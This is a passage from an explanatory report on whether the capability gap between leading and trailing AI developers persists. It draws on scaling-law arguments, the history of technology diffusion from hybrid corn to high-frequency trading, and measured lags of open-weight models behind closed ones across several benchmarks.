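The paper acknowledges that its calculation counts some algorithmic progress twice. The calculation also assumes someone sells a model of the right size, so a restricted release would prevent users from catching up however cheap inference became. Finally, it fixes the budget per token, but a demanding job may need millions of tokens, so a user who catches up in quality can still afford far less work at that quality.

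### Long tasks and contests

A small difference in error can matter a great deal when a task has many steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the basic arithmetic. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is

H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p).

An AI system that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task without error. At 99.9% accuracy per step, it has the same chance of completing a 693-step task. A test of single steps would show an improvement of only 0.9 percentage points.

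The paper tests whether real models behave this way by giving them a dictionary of words with numbers attached and asking them to keep a running total as the words come in. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models did the first step almost perfectly, but accuracy fell below 50% within 15 turns even for the best of this group, Qwen3-32B. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns. Accuracy per step also dropped as the task went on, partly because models that saw their own earlier mistakes made more of them. Letting models reason before answering largely fixed this. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps in a single turn, while R1, its reasoning counterpart, managed over 100. Both are open-weight models, so a new training method can sometimes give a follower the kind of gains a leader gets from model size. The formula also overstates the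 leader's advantage wherever agents can check and repair their work.

A year later, two colleagues from the same laboratory joined the three authors of *Meek Models* to generalise the argument. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, call a measure of performance P "meek" if, for any two growth rates b > a > 1,

P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀) → 0 as t grows,

and "mighty" if the difference persists. They prove that every measure with an upper limit is meek. A measure without one is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C (under a mild condition on its shape). Hardly anything grows that slowly: log log C rises by just 0.7 when compute goes from 10²⁶ operations to 10⁵². Test scores stop at 100%, so they are meek. The length of task a model can complete has no such limit, and in the available data it rises as a power of compute, so it is mighty.

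One underlying trend can produce both results. Fogelson and colleagues take the time horizon measured by the research organisation METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. They let it double every seven months for the leader and about half as fast for a meek developer, starting from GPT-4 in March 2023. Their formulas give these values:

| Start of year | Leader's horizon | Meek developer's horizon | Leader's success on one-hour tasks | Meek developer's success on one-hour tasks |
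|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 9 hours | 1.2 hours | 87% | 53% |
| 2030 | 318 hours | 8 hours | 99% | 86% |

The curves are meant as illustrations, not forecasts. A firm that needs an hour's bookkeeping checked would care less and less which model it used. But a firm that wants to hand over a two-month project would still find the cheaper model far from adequate in 2030, when the leader's model could finish such a project about half the time. Models could therefore converge on short tasks while the leader's advantage on long projects grows, and we can't determine from the theory how much of the economy each kind of work makes up.

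Direct contests also magnify small differences. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) trained about 200 models to play Hex and found that a player with twice its opponent's training compute won roughly two games in three. If that pattern held for the leader and the meek developer, whose spending ratio grows 3.57-fold each year, the leader would win 78% of games after one year and 98% after three. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) found a weaker effect in Connect Four and Pentago, where a player with twice the compute wins about 59% of games.

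In all these games, further compute makes no difference once both sides approach perfect play. Reaching that point in Hex takes under three hours on one graphics card for a nine-by-nine board, but each extra row and column multiplies the compute required by seven. A lawsuit or a takeover battle has far more possible moves than a small Hex board, so perfect play is probably much harder to reach, though luck and the facts of the case will decide many of these contests anyway.

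### New training methods and secret ones

The scaling law describes models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that succeeded. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether their argument applies to models trained this way, because these models can learn skills that the text never contained.

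Later experiments give mixed evidence on whether developers' capabilities converge. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) models the gains from reinforcement learning as an S-shaped curve in compute that levels off at a ceiling. Rivals would converge if they shared the same ceiling, but its height depends on the training recipe. A developer with a better recipe could therefore keep its advantage after both have levelled off, until the recipe leaks or rivals find their own. The ceiling may also be too far away to matter yet. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), most developers' runs end long before the plateau and are well described by a simpler law, in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Under that law, if a leader's compute grows faster than its rival's by a constant factor each year, its lead widens by the same number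 of points each year.

Differences in loss between models still matter after reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that a model's loss before reinforcement learning closely predicted its performance afterwards, with correlations of −0.93 to −0.99. A developer whose model has higher loss before reinforcement learning therefore tends to end up with a model that is worse at reasoning.

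The argument also depends on algorithmic progress reaching everyone at the same rate, which secrecy could prevent. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. At the frontier, training compute explained 80–90% of the differences in performance, so the leaders owed their position mostly to spending. Among smaller models, some developers were up to 61 times as efficient with compute as others. The efficiency estimates include help from a stronger teacher model, so some of that gap may be due to distillation rather than secret methods. Proprietary methods therefore seem to have more effect on which developers can follow at low cost than on which ones lead.

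Even published algorithms may help large developers more than small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, retrained small models with and without the main innovations of the preceding decade. An earlier study, the source of the 2.8 in *Meek Models*, estimated that algorithms improved efficiency 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The new experiments suggest a gain of about 3,400-fold for training runs at the 2023 frontier, but perhaps only 20-fold for very small ones. The biggest advance, the switch to the transformer architecture that language models now use, brings larger gains to developers with more compute.

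That result, from the same lead author, weakens the convergence argument considerably. A 20-fold gain over the period is about 1.3-fold a year. If only the meek developer's rate is changed, from 2.8 to 1.3, the difference in loss peaks after 4.7 years at about 0.42, twice the original peak. After ten years it is still about 0.32, compared with 0.09 in the original model. This is an extreme case, because a $1,000 budget already buys far more compute than those smallest runs used. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates faster efficiency gains, of four- to eightfold a year, but it lacked the data to test whether the gains depend on scale. The developers' losses still converge at any of these rates, provided some progress keeps reaching the smaller developers, though this could take decades.

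### What would tell the two models apart

*Meek Models* offers only thin evidence, as it acknowledges. It compares the best model overall with the best one priced between 50 cents and $1 per million tokens, and finds that the gap in their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, narrowed sharply. When models were sorted by number of parameters, a rough stand-in for training cost, the gap appeared constant or even growing, and the paper calls the data inconclusive. The price comparison doesn't support the argument about training cost, because a developer may spend heavily on training a model and then sell it at a low price. Pilz and colleagues would also expect the gap on MMLU-Pro to narrow, since no score can exceed 100%.

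A fair test would hold the follower's budget fixed, which comparisons of open and closed models don't do. The companies behind the best open-weight models have raised their spending and can learn from the leaders' outputs. If their lag stays at a few months, that is evidence of how quickly well-funded followers can copy, but it is little evidence about a developer with $1,000. For that developer, *Meek Models* predicts a lag that grows by nearly six months a year. A constant lag would mean that low-budget developers were gaining efficiency faster than even the convergence argument assumes.

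For firms that buy AI, the more useful evidence is how they respond when a better model comes out. *Meek Models* would gain support if customers moved more of their work, including long projects, to cheap models each year and became unwilling to pay extra for the best. Pilz and colleagues' emphasis would be the better guide if each new frontier model made possible valuable work that the cheap models of the time could not do at all. In that case, performance on one older task after another could reach its maximum without shrinking the leaders' advantage.

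## What earlier technologies show about early adopters and latecomers

Earlier technologies offer evidence on how quickly firms start using a better tool and how long the first users profit from it, neither of which can be inferred from training costs or scaling laws. Economists have followed seed, electric motors, telephones, office software and trading cables from their first users to their last, in some cases over more than a century. Newer technologies have generally spread faster than older ones, but early users have sometimes kept their advantage even when a technology spread fast.

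### How fast earlier technologies spread

Hybrid corn is maize grown from seed that breeders produce by crossing selected lines. It yields 15 to 20% more than ordinary maize, and American farmers began planting it on a large scale in the early 1930s. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, described its spread in each state and district with a logistic curve:

share of corn land under hybrids = K ÷ (1 + e^(−(a + bt))).

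Here t is time in years, K is the ceiling at which the share levels off, b is the speed of the climb, and a sets when the climb starts. The curve is a stretched S, with adoption slow at first, fastest at the halfway point, and slow again near the ceiling. The share takes four years to climb from 12% to 88% of its ceiling when b = 1, and eight years when b = 0.5.

*Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) explains why some places adopted hybrid corn so much later than others. Parts of Iowa had 10% of their corn land under hybrids in 1936, while parts of Alabama reached that level only after 1948. For most of those years, nobody was selling Alabama farmers a hybrid worth planting, so the delay can't simply be put down to their conservatism. A hybrid suited to Iowa's growing season may do badly further south, so breeders had to develop new ones for each region. Seed companies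 began where they expected to sell the most, and they tended to arrive earlier in areas more densely planted with corn (a rank correlation of 0.7, or 0.9 without the Southeast). Minnesota and Wisconsin got hybrids sooner than the size of their markets would suggest because their public experiment stations had started work early.

Once farmers could buy hybrid corn seed, how quickly they adopted it depended largely on how much they stood to gain. A 15 to 20% increase in yield is 7.5 to 10 bushels on an acre that yields 50, but only three or four on an acre that yields 20. Large gains were also easier to notice, which mattered because farmers doubted the new seed and almost none planted all their corn with it the first time. By 1959 hybrids covered nearly all the corn land in most of the Corn Belt. In the dry western parts of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota, they levelled off at 30 to 60%,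 because much of the land yielded too little to repay the cost of the seed. Sociologists had explained late adoption by education, personality and social standing. Griliches found that measures of living standards did not help explain the differences between states, but he admitted that poverty and low corn yields were so closely correlated that the data could hardly separate their effects.

Hybrid corn began to spread in a district when suitable seed became available, and its profitability determined how fast it spread. Farmers needed little besides the seed to try it, since they could buy a small amount, plant the corner of a field and compare the results at harvest.

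Electric motors took far longer to spread through factories. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a manufacturer probably first used it to run machinery a year later. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the system that electric power had to replace. In a typical factory, one steam engine or water wheel turned long iron shafts hung from the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows beneath the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole room or the entire factory.

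The first factory owners to electrify mostly replaced the steam engine with a large motor and left the shafts and belts in place. In one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms this way. Later, owners divided their machines into groups, each with a shorter shaft and its own motor. The last step was the unit drive, a separate motor for every machine, which let engineers do without the shafts and arrange a factory around the flow of work.

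At the end of the 1880s, electric motors supplied less than 0.5% of the power driving machinery in American manufacturing. Their share was about 5% in 1899 and 11% in 1904, passed half only around 1920, and reached 78% in 1929. In Devine's figures, productivity trends changed at about the time motors passed the halfway mark. Output per hour of work grew by 1.3% a year before 1919 and 3.1% a year afterwards. Output per unit of capital fell by half between 1879 and 1919, then rose by half over the next ten years.

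The economic historian Paul David used this episode to explain why productivity was hardly growing in the 1980s even though companies were buying computers in great numbers. His *Computer and Dynamo* (1989) drew the parallel between the two machines, and an article on the same theme made it famous in 1990. He restated the argument after a decade of debate in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000). In his analysis, the productivity surge of the 1920s was strongly associated with the spread of the unit drive. Group drive had added to costs, because factories paid for motors and still kept shafts and belts. The real price of power also fell slowly at first, by only 1.3% a year between 1892 and 1902, then by 6.8% a year over the following decade and 10% a year from 1912 to 1920.

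Complementary investment determined how much factories gained from electric motors. A manufacturer who bought motors in 1890 had them about thirty years before the typical factory, but the large savings came from new layouts, ways of handling materials, and skills that hardly anyone had yet worked out. Some early buyers may still have done well, such as clothing makers and printers, who valued the motors' cleanliness and steady speed from the start. The figures cover whole industries, so they can't show how individual early buyers fared.

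Delays between countries were longer still. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them on average 45 years after their invention. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) extended the work to 25 technologies in 139 countries and found an average delay of 42 years. The average was 130 years for mechanical spindles, used to spin thread, 49 for telephones, 14 for personal computers and six for the internet.

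Comin and Mestieri distinguish the adoption lag, which is the delay before a technology arrives in a country, from how intensively the country uses it afterwards. On a graph of use over time, a longer lag moves a country's curve to the right and lower intensity moves it down. They adjust for richer countries buying more of everything, and set the average intensity of 17 Western countries (a group that includes Japan) at 100%. The table applies their fitted trends to technologies invented in three different years.

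| Year of invention | Typical adoption lag in Western countries | Typical adoption lag elsewhere | Intensity of use elsewhere, relative to Western countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 55% |
| 1900 | 20 years | 34 years | 37% |
| 1980 | 11 years | 14 years | 25% |

Non-Western countries once adopted new technologies about 42 years later than Western countries, but that lag has fallen to less than four years. However, the newer the technology, the less they use it compared with Western countries. Over the same period, average income in Western countries rose from 1.9 times that of other countries in 1820 to 7.2 times in 2000. When Comin and Mestieri put the two technology trends into a model of economic growth, it reproduced about three quarters of this increase in the income gap. Longer adoption lags explain much of the increase in the nineteenth century, and less intensive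 use explains it in the twentieth.

Comin and Mestieri discarded about a third of the pairs of countries and technologies because the estimated lag was imprecise or implausible. Their measure of intensity also combines everything that holds back use, from taxes to missing roads and scarce credit, without separating the causes. An earlier paper, *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006), gives a more hopeful picture. It found that countries' use of a typical technology converged by 4% a year, which halves a gap in about 17 years, and that convergence was three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925. This finding and Comin and Mestieri's can both hold if latecomers narrow their initial gap quickly and then settle at a lower level of use.

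Mobile networks seem to be an exception. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) repeated the analysis with newer technologies and put developing countries' intensity at 98% of the advanced economies' level for third-generation (3G) networks and 135% for 4G. But these figures count everyone who lives within reach of a network, whether or not they own a phone. For personal computers, where the data count machines, developing countries reach only about half the advanced economies' level. The mobile figures are therefore good evidence that availability has converged, but they don't show how much people use the networks.

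### Whether early adopters kept their gains

Farmers' profit from a new technology was often short-lived. The American economist Willard Cochrane explained why in *Farm Prices: Myth and Reality* (1958). His model starts with farmers who each grow too little to affect the market price, so each always has a reason to adopt anything that lowers costs or raises yields (*Farmers as Price Takers*, 2005). But when most farmers adopt it, they produce much more, and the price falls.

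Suppose an acre yields 50 bushels, costs $45 to farm, and corn sells for $1 a bushel. The farmer earns $5. Better seed raises the yield to 60 bushels and the cost to $47, so the first farmer to plant it earns $13. Once most farmers have planted it, the extra corn pushes the price down to 85 cents. A farmer with the new seed then earns $4, less than before the seed existed, and a farmer with the old seed loses $2.50. Latecomers have to adopt the seed to avoid a loss. Cochrane called this a treadmill because farmers keep moving without getting ahead. Most of the benefit goes to the people who buy the corn.

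In this example, the early adopter on a 200-acre farm earns an extra $1,600 a year until the price falls, and can keep whatever that money buys. Cochrane later described how innovative farmers bought the land of neighbours who had fallen behind. A temporary lead in technology could become a permanent lead in acreage, even though everyone had the same seed by then. The profit from the seed itself disappeared because supply was cheap and the product was the same whoever grew it.

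Nicholas Carr argued in "IT Doesn't Matter" (*Harvard Business Review*, 2003) that information technology had become too common to set any company apart, much as resource-based theory would predict. Its share of American companies' capital spending had grown from less than 5% in 1965 to nearly half by the end of the 1990s. One of his examples was American Hospital Supply, a distributor that introduced its own electronic ordering system for hospitals in 1976. Between 1978 and 1983 its sales grew by 13% a year and its profits by 18%, well above the industry average. Then personal computers and open networks let hospitals order from many suppliers, and the private system became a burden.

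Carr advised companies to spend less, let others go first, and worry more about failures and security than about gaining an advantage. He cited a comparison of 7,500 large American companies, in which the 25 with the best returns spent 0.8% of their revenue on information technology and the typical company spent 3.7%. This is weak evidence, because a successful company has more revenue, so the same spending is a smaller share of it. The hospital example is more persuasive about early access. The supplier's lead lasted for years while it controlled the system, and disappeared when customers could get something as good elsewhere.

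Andrew McAfee and Erik Brynjolfsson reached a different conclusion in "Investing in the IT That Makes a Competitive Difference" (2008), also in the *Harvard Business Review*. They found that the gap in profit margins between the best and worst performers among publicly traded American companies had widened since the mid-1990s, most of all in the industries that used the most information technology. If computers were a commodity like electricity, companies in those industries should have become more alike.

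They explain the result with cases such as the pharmacy chain CVS. Customers often came to collect a prescription only to find a problem with their insurance. CVS moved the insurance check to when the customer dropped off the prescription, and built the new order of steps into its pharmacists' software. Within about a year, more than 4,000 pharmacies were working this way, and customer satisfaction had risen from 86 to 91 points. A competitor could buy similar software, but it would still have had to find the better process and get its staff to follow it.

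Carr was largely right about the software, and McAfee and Brynjolfsson were largely right about the companies that used it, so complementary investment again helped determine which companies gained an advantage. But in their data, companies in the industries that relied most on computers also changed places more often in the sales rankings, so the leaders' positions were not secure. This may be because a competitor with a better idea could now copy it across thousands of branches as quickly as the leaders could. The evidence is a correlation across industries, and other changes in those industries could explain part of it.

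A wider study found that productivity gaps between firms grew in many countries. In *The Best versus the Rest* (2016), Dan Andrews, Chiara Criscuolo and Peter Gal of the OECD compared the most productive 5% of firms in each industry with all the others. Between 2001 and 2013, output per worker grew by 2.8% a year at the leading manufacturers and 0.6% at the rest. In services the figures were 3.6% and 0.4%. Over twelve years at these rates, the ratio of output per worker at the leading firms to that at the rest rises by about 30% in manufacturing and 46% in services. The gap grew most in services that depend heavily on information technology, and more where governments had done less to open markets to competition.

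Followers could buy most of the same computers and software throughout this period, so access alone can't explain the divergence. Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal think that knowledge spread more slowly from the leaders to everyone else because using new technology well increasingly required skills and organisation that a firm could not simply buy. They also found signs of winner-take-all competition, which can arise because a digital service that works for one customer costs little to extend to a million. Complementary investment matters under both explanations, and under the second, firms also gain from ranking ahead of their competitors.

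The study doesn't show that early adopters became the leaders. It reselects its top group each year, so the members can change, and there is no record of when each firm first bought its technology. Over time, though, more of the leaders had already been near the top a couple of years before. This fits poorly with the shuffling of ranks that McAfee and Brynjolfsson saw in earlier American data and suggests that rankings may have become more stable.

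High-speed trading is the clearest case of a gain that did not shrink as the technology spread. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), by Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim, takes as its main example two investments that follow the S&P 500 index of American shares: a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York. When the price of one moves, the other should follow almost at once. The first trader to react can buy or sell the second investment at its old price.

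The typical opportunity of this kind lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and seven by 2011. Traders had become much faster, and one company had spent about $300 million on a straighter cable between Chicago and New York that cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. The typical profit stayed at about 0.08 index points per unit traded, or $4 on a futures contract. Budish, Cramton and Shim estimate the total profit from this pair alone at roughly $75 million a year. That total varied with market volatility, but faster trading did not reduce it.

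The first trader to act takes the profit, whether the lead is a second or a microsecond, and the size of the profit depends on how far the price jumps. Making everyone faster therefore only raises the speed needed to win and the cost of reaching it. In the economists' model, traders keep buying speed until their spending uses up the profit. Ordinary investors pay for the race through slightly worse prices, because the dealers who quote prices must protect themselves against faster traders. The economists suggested processing orders in batches at short, fixed intervals, so that traders would have to compete on price instead of speed.

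Firms must constantly renew an early lead in such a race. Microwave links soon carried prices between Chicago and New York faster than the new cable could. Yet a few firms can afford to keep renewing their lead. Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill found in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022) that six firms won more than 80% of the races to trade large British companies' shares. The same six also accounted for most of the losses, so even the leading firms often came second.

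### How far the comparison with AI holds

David himself warned against predicting one technology's future from another's past. He had found that electric motors spread through American factories between 1899 and 1914 at almost exactly the same rate as computers spread through American businesses between 1979 and 1997, about 26% a year on his measures. He thought the match was more likely a coincidence than a sign of the same cause, and he expected the future of computing to depend on decisions that companies and governments had yet to make. The same caution applies to AI, which differs from earlier technologies in at least three ways that affect the value of early access.

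**Delivery takes almost no time.** A developer can offer a new model to customers in most countries on the same day, without breeding a local variety or laying a cable. A model on general sale therefore faces no delay like the twelve years between Iowa and Alabama. According to Fink and colleagues, the United States accounted for more than 70% of generative AI traffic at launch but about 25% a month later. Customers can also test AI as cheaply as a farmer could test seed, by giving it a few tasks and checking the results. Adoption should be quick wherever the benefit is large and easy to see.

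The electric motor is a better guide where using AI well means reorganising work. Suppose one insurer gets a model in January and needs three years to rebuild its claims department around it. A competitor that gets the same model in May but needs only two years will finish eight months earlier. In such work, getting access a few months early matters less than how fast a firm can change.

AI could shorten these changes because it can write the new software, draft procedures and train staff, whereas a motor could not redesign the factory. That would make access to a good model more valuable, since the model would also speed up the complementary investment. But AI keeps changing while firms adapt to it. David observed that constant software releases in the 1980s and 1990s disrupted the routines that make office work efficient. A firm that redesigns its work around one model may have to do so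 again for the next one, while a latecomer can skip the first redesign.

Comin and Mestieri's results suggest another way equal access could disappoint. Two countries or companies might get the same model on the same day but use it in very different amounts. This gap could be wider with AI than with earlier technologies, since richer users can run more agents. If earlier technologies are a guide, arrival dates will be a poor predictor of who gains most.

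**The supplier of a closed AI model can refuse to sell access, or stop selling it.** Seed companies reached poor corn districts late, but they had no reason to turn away a farmer who wanted to buy. Farmers had to buy hybrid seed again each year because the next generation loses much of its vigour. But a farmer who lost a supplier could go to another or return to ordinary seed, and a factory owner who disliked the electricity company could install a generator. A customer who loses access to a closed model has no copy to use instead, although an open-weight model may provide a weaker substitute.

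Restricting who can buy a technology can stop the treadmill. In the corn example, the price of corn falls because other farmers can buy the seed too. If the seed company had sold only to one farmer in a hundred, the price would hardly have moved, and those farmers would have earned $13 an acre for as long as the arrangement lasted. American Hospital Supply's ordering system worked somewhat like this until other systems caught up. The farm treadmill is therefore a good analogy for AI on general sale, such as a translation service that every agency can use, but a poor one for AI that only a few firms may use, unless another developer soon offers something as good.

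Supply matters less when firms compete for rank. High-speed traders could all buy faster equipment, but being the fastest was still profitable. The same could happen where firms use AI to trade or to bid for the same contract. It is uncertain how much of the economy will work like this. Most goods and services are unlike either corn or high-speed trading, because buyers care about quality and have habits and loyalties.

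**An AI model may help to build its successor.** Hybrid corn is a partial precedent, because Griliches described it as a new method of developing better corn, not as a single invention. But a better hybrid did not help breeders produce the next one any faster. Public experiment stations and private companies both bred corn, so no single firm controlled breeding.

Computers are a closer precedent for AI, since engineers have long used them to design the next generation of chips. But the chip makers sold those computers to almost anyone, including their competitors, and the improvement spread through the industry. An AI developer can keep its best model for its own researchers, use it to build a better one, and sell outsiders only an older version. If the model speeds up research enough, the developer's lead could grow even while customers see steady progress and falling prices. None of the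 technologies in this history combined a tool that improved itself with a supplier that could keep it private, so they give little guidance on how large such a lead could become.

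## How many months cheaper and open models lag the frontier

Researchers can measure how long a lead in AI lasts by counting back from an open-weight model's release to the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high. By this method, the best open-weight models of 2026 have mostly been two to seven months behind the best closed models on public sale. The lag appears to be longer on tests that developers can't prepare for, and it is about a year for models small enough to run on a home computer.

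### Looking back from an open model

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) applied the method to an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 became the first closed model on public sale to reach that level. Amazon's open-weight Ergo followed on 1 December with a score of 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 175 days earlier. Among older releases, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek's R1 130 days and Kimi K3 95 days.

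An open model's lag is shortest on the day it comes out and grows by a day every day until a better open model replaces it, so K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by 3 December. A firm that relies on open models is therefore usually further behind than the release-day figures.

On 3 December the capability gap was 31 points, with the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, at 368. Ergo scored only 14 points below K3.1 Pro, although the closed models that first reached their scores came out 84 days apart. A point may not represent the same difference in ability everywhere on the scale. Still, closed models seem to have improved faster in the autumn than in the summer, so by December a lag of about three months meant a larger difference in ability.

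Nobody can yet say how long Fable 5.2's lead will last, and extrapolating from past lags is risky. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* used the same kind of lag to predict that open models would draw level on that date, but Raschka measured a lag of 93 days that day.

### Why Epoch's eight points became four months

The most widely used scale for these comparisons is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds from nearly 40 standard tests, called benchmarks. Few models have been run on every test, and 40% on a hard test may be better than 90% on an easy one. The index therefore estimates each test's difficulty from the models that were run on several tests, and gives each model one score. Globaia, which publishes a chart of the index, explains that the scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences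 between models' scores are meaningful. Scores also shift slightly as Epoch adds results. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in May 2026 and 151.0 in September.

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Llama 3.1 405B rated level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months and an average capability gap of 8 points. The increase in the lag is within the margin of error, so it doesn't show that open models were falling further behind.

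The two figures for 2026 seem to contradict each other. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points should take

8 ÷ 14 × 12 = 6.9 months.

Most of the difference comes from Epoch's definition of catching up. Epoch randomly resamples its test results many times and recalculates the index each time to see how much the scores depend on chance. If an open model beats a closed one in at least 5% of these versions, Epoch counts it as having caught up, even if its main score is lower. At the trend rate, scores rise only 4.7 points in four months, so this rule in effect disregards about 3 of the 8 points. The 2025 estimate was also lenient, counting DeepSeek-V2, with 125 points, as having caught up with GPT-4, which had 126.

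When Epoch requires the open model's main score to be higher than the frontier model's, the average lag rises to six months. The remaining one-month difference from the seven-month estimate is unsurprising, because the frontier rises in jumps and the trend is a straight line. For a firm choosing between models in early 2026, six or seven months is the better estimate, because the four-month figure can count an open model as caught up even when its main score is lower.

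Kimi K3, released on 16 July, then narrowed the gap. It has 157.3 points in Epoch's September data, a score closed models had passed 4.4 months earlier, on 5 March, with GPT-5.4 Pro. Claude Fable 5, the best closed model in the data in July, was 5.2 points ahead of K3, which is also 4.4 months at the trend rate.

The two calculations don't always agree so well. R1 scored 139.7 in January 2025, about midway between o1-mini (September 2024) and o1 (December 2024). Since o1 was the first closed model to pass R1's score, the strict method puts R1 only 34 days behind, compared with 130 days on the index that Raschka used. An average over several models is more reliable than any single model's lag.

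Closed developers also sell older capabilities cheaply, through small models offered alongside their best ones. GPT-5.6 Luna, from OpenAI's cheapest line, scored 156.2 in July 2026, five months after the frontier reached that level. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was also about five months behind the frontier in August. A company that forbids open-weight models would therefore not have had to wait much longer than one that allows them for a cheap model of the same ability.

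### One model, seven different lags

GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, shows how much the measured lag depends on the test. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the programmer yaroslavvb (2026), compared it with closed models on another Artificial Analysis index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested its general abilities and its skill at breaking into computer systems. *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis, tested it on the kind of work people give to agents, such as software engineering and online research.

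The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested it for cyber skills. AISI gave models 70 short tasks and had them attack simulated company networks for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The table also includes the lag implied by Epoch's September scores.

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model that sets the lag | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
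| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber skills overall (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| General abilities (CAISI) | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| Agent work (Cloutier and colleagues) | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| Attacks on simulated networks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | almost 7 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (Epoch AI) | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 (1 point higher) | 7 months |

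**Developers can train models for public tests.** They can use tasks that closely resemble a well-known benchmark, and its questions may also end up in the training data by accident. A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks found that open-weight models were four to six months behind closed models on nine public tests but eight to ten months behind on eight private ones, whose questions outsiders can't see. It measured the time from when a closed model crossed a threshold, usually set at every 5% of the score, to when an open model crossed the same one.

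Private tests have problems too. Testers often run Chinese open-weight models through third-party hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and those companies' software may make the models perform slightly worse. OpenAI had access to material from one of the private tests, which could have raised its models' scores and made the lag look longer. The set of tests is also small. But Epoch, too, says open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks.

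A firm's own work is more like a private test than a public one, since no AI developer has trained on that firm's contracts or its twenty-year-old software, so the lag on such work may be closer to eight months than to four. Cloutier and colleagues report, for example, that Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their tests, but that SemiAnalysis staff still preferred Fable for their daily work, partly because Anthropic's software for using it was better.

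**Open models may have more trouble with long tasks.** The longest simulated attack in AISI's study had 32 steps on a network of about 20 computers, and AISI estimated it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 through step 11 and then stalled, ending about where the older Opus 4.5 did. The result doesn't show whether the model lacked a particular hacking skill or lost track of its plan. AISI considers these simulations weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them.

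Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag from METR's time horizons, the length of task that a model completes half the time. It arrives at 4.4 months. The best closed models' horizon doubles every 5.5 months, so the ratio between the closed and the open horizon is

2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) = 1.74.

If the best closed model can do twelve-hour tasks, the best open one can do tasks of about seven hours.

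**The best open-weight models are too large for most people's computers.** A good consumer graphics card has 24 or 32 gigabytes of memory, at most about 2% of the size of Kimi K3's weights. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, an overview of the group's research, includes its August 2025 finding that models small enough for such a card match frontier performance after a lag of six to twelve months.

A rough comparison using Epoch's later scores suggests that the lag for home users hasn't obviously shrunk. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, from April 2026, has 35 billion parameters, which take up 17.5 gigabytes when compressed to four bits each, as is common. The model scored 145.0, though compression may lower that a little. The best closed models had passed that score twelve months earlier, with OpenAI's o3. Google's similarly sized Gemma 4 was more than 15 months behind. Anyone who must keep data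 on an ordinary office computer therefore has to wait about a year for a capability, rather than a few months.

**The comparisons leave out unreleased models.** Raschka counts only publicly available models, and Epoch can't score a model without enough public test results. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after finishing its training. Any lead a developer's own staff have over the public adds to the published lags, although open-weight developers also have unreleased models.

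### Whether the lag is shrinking

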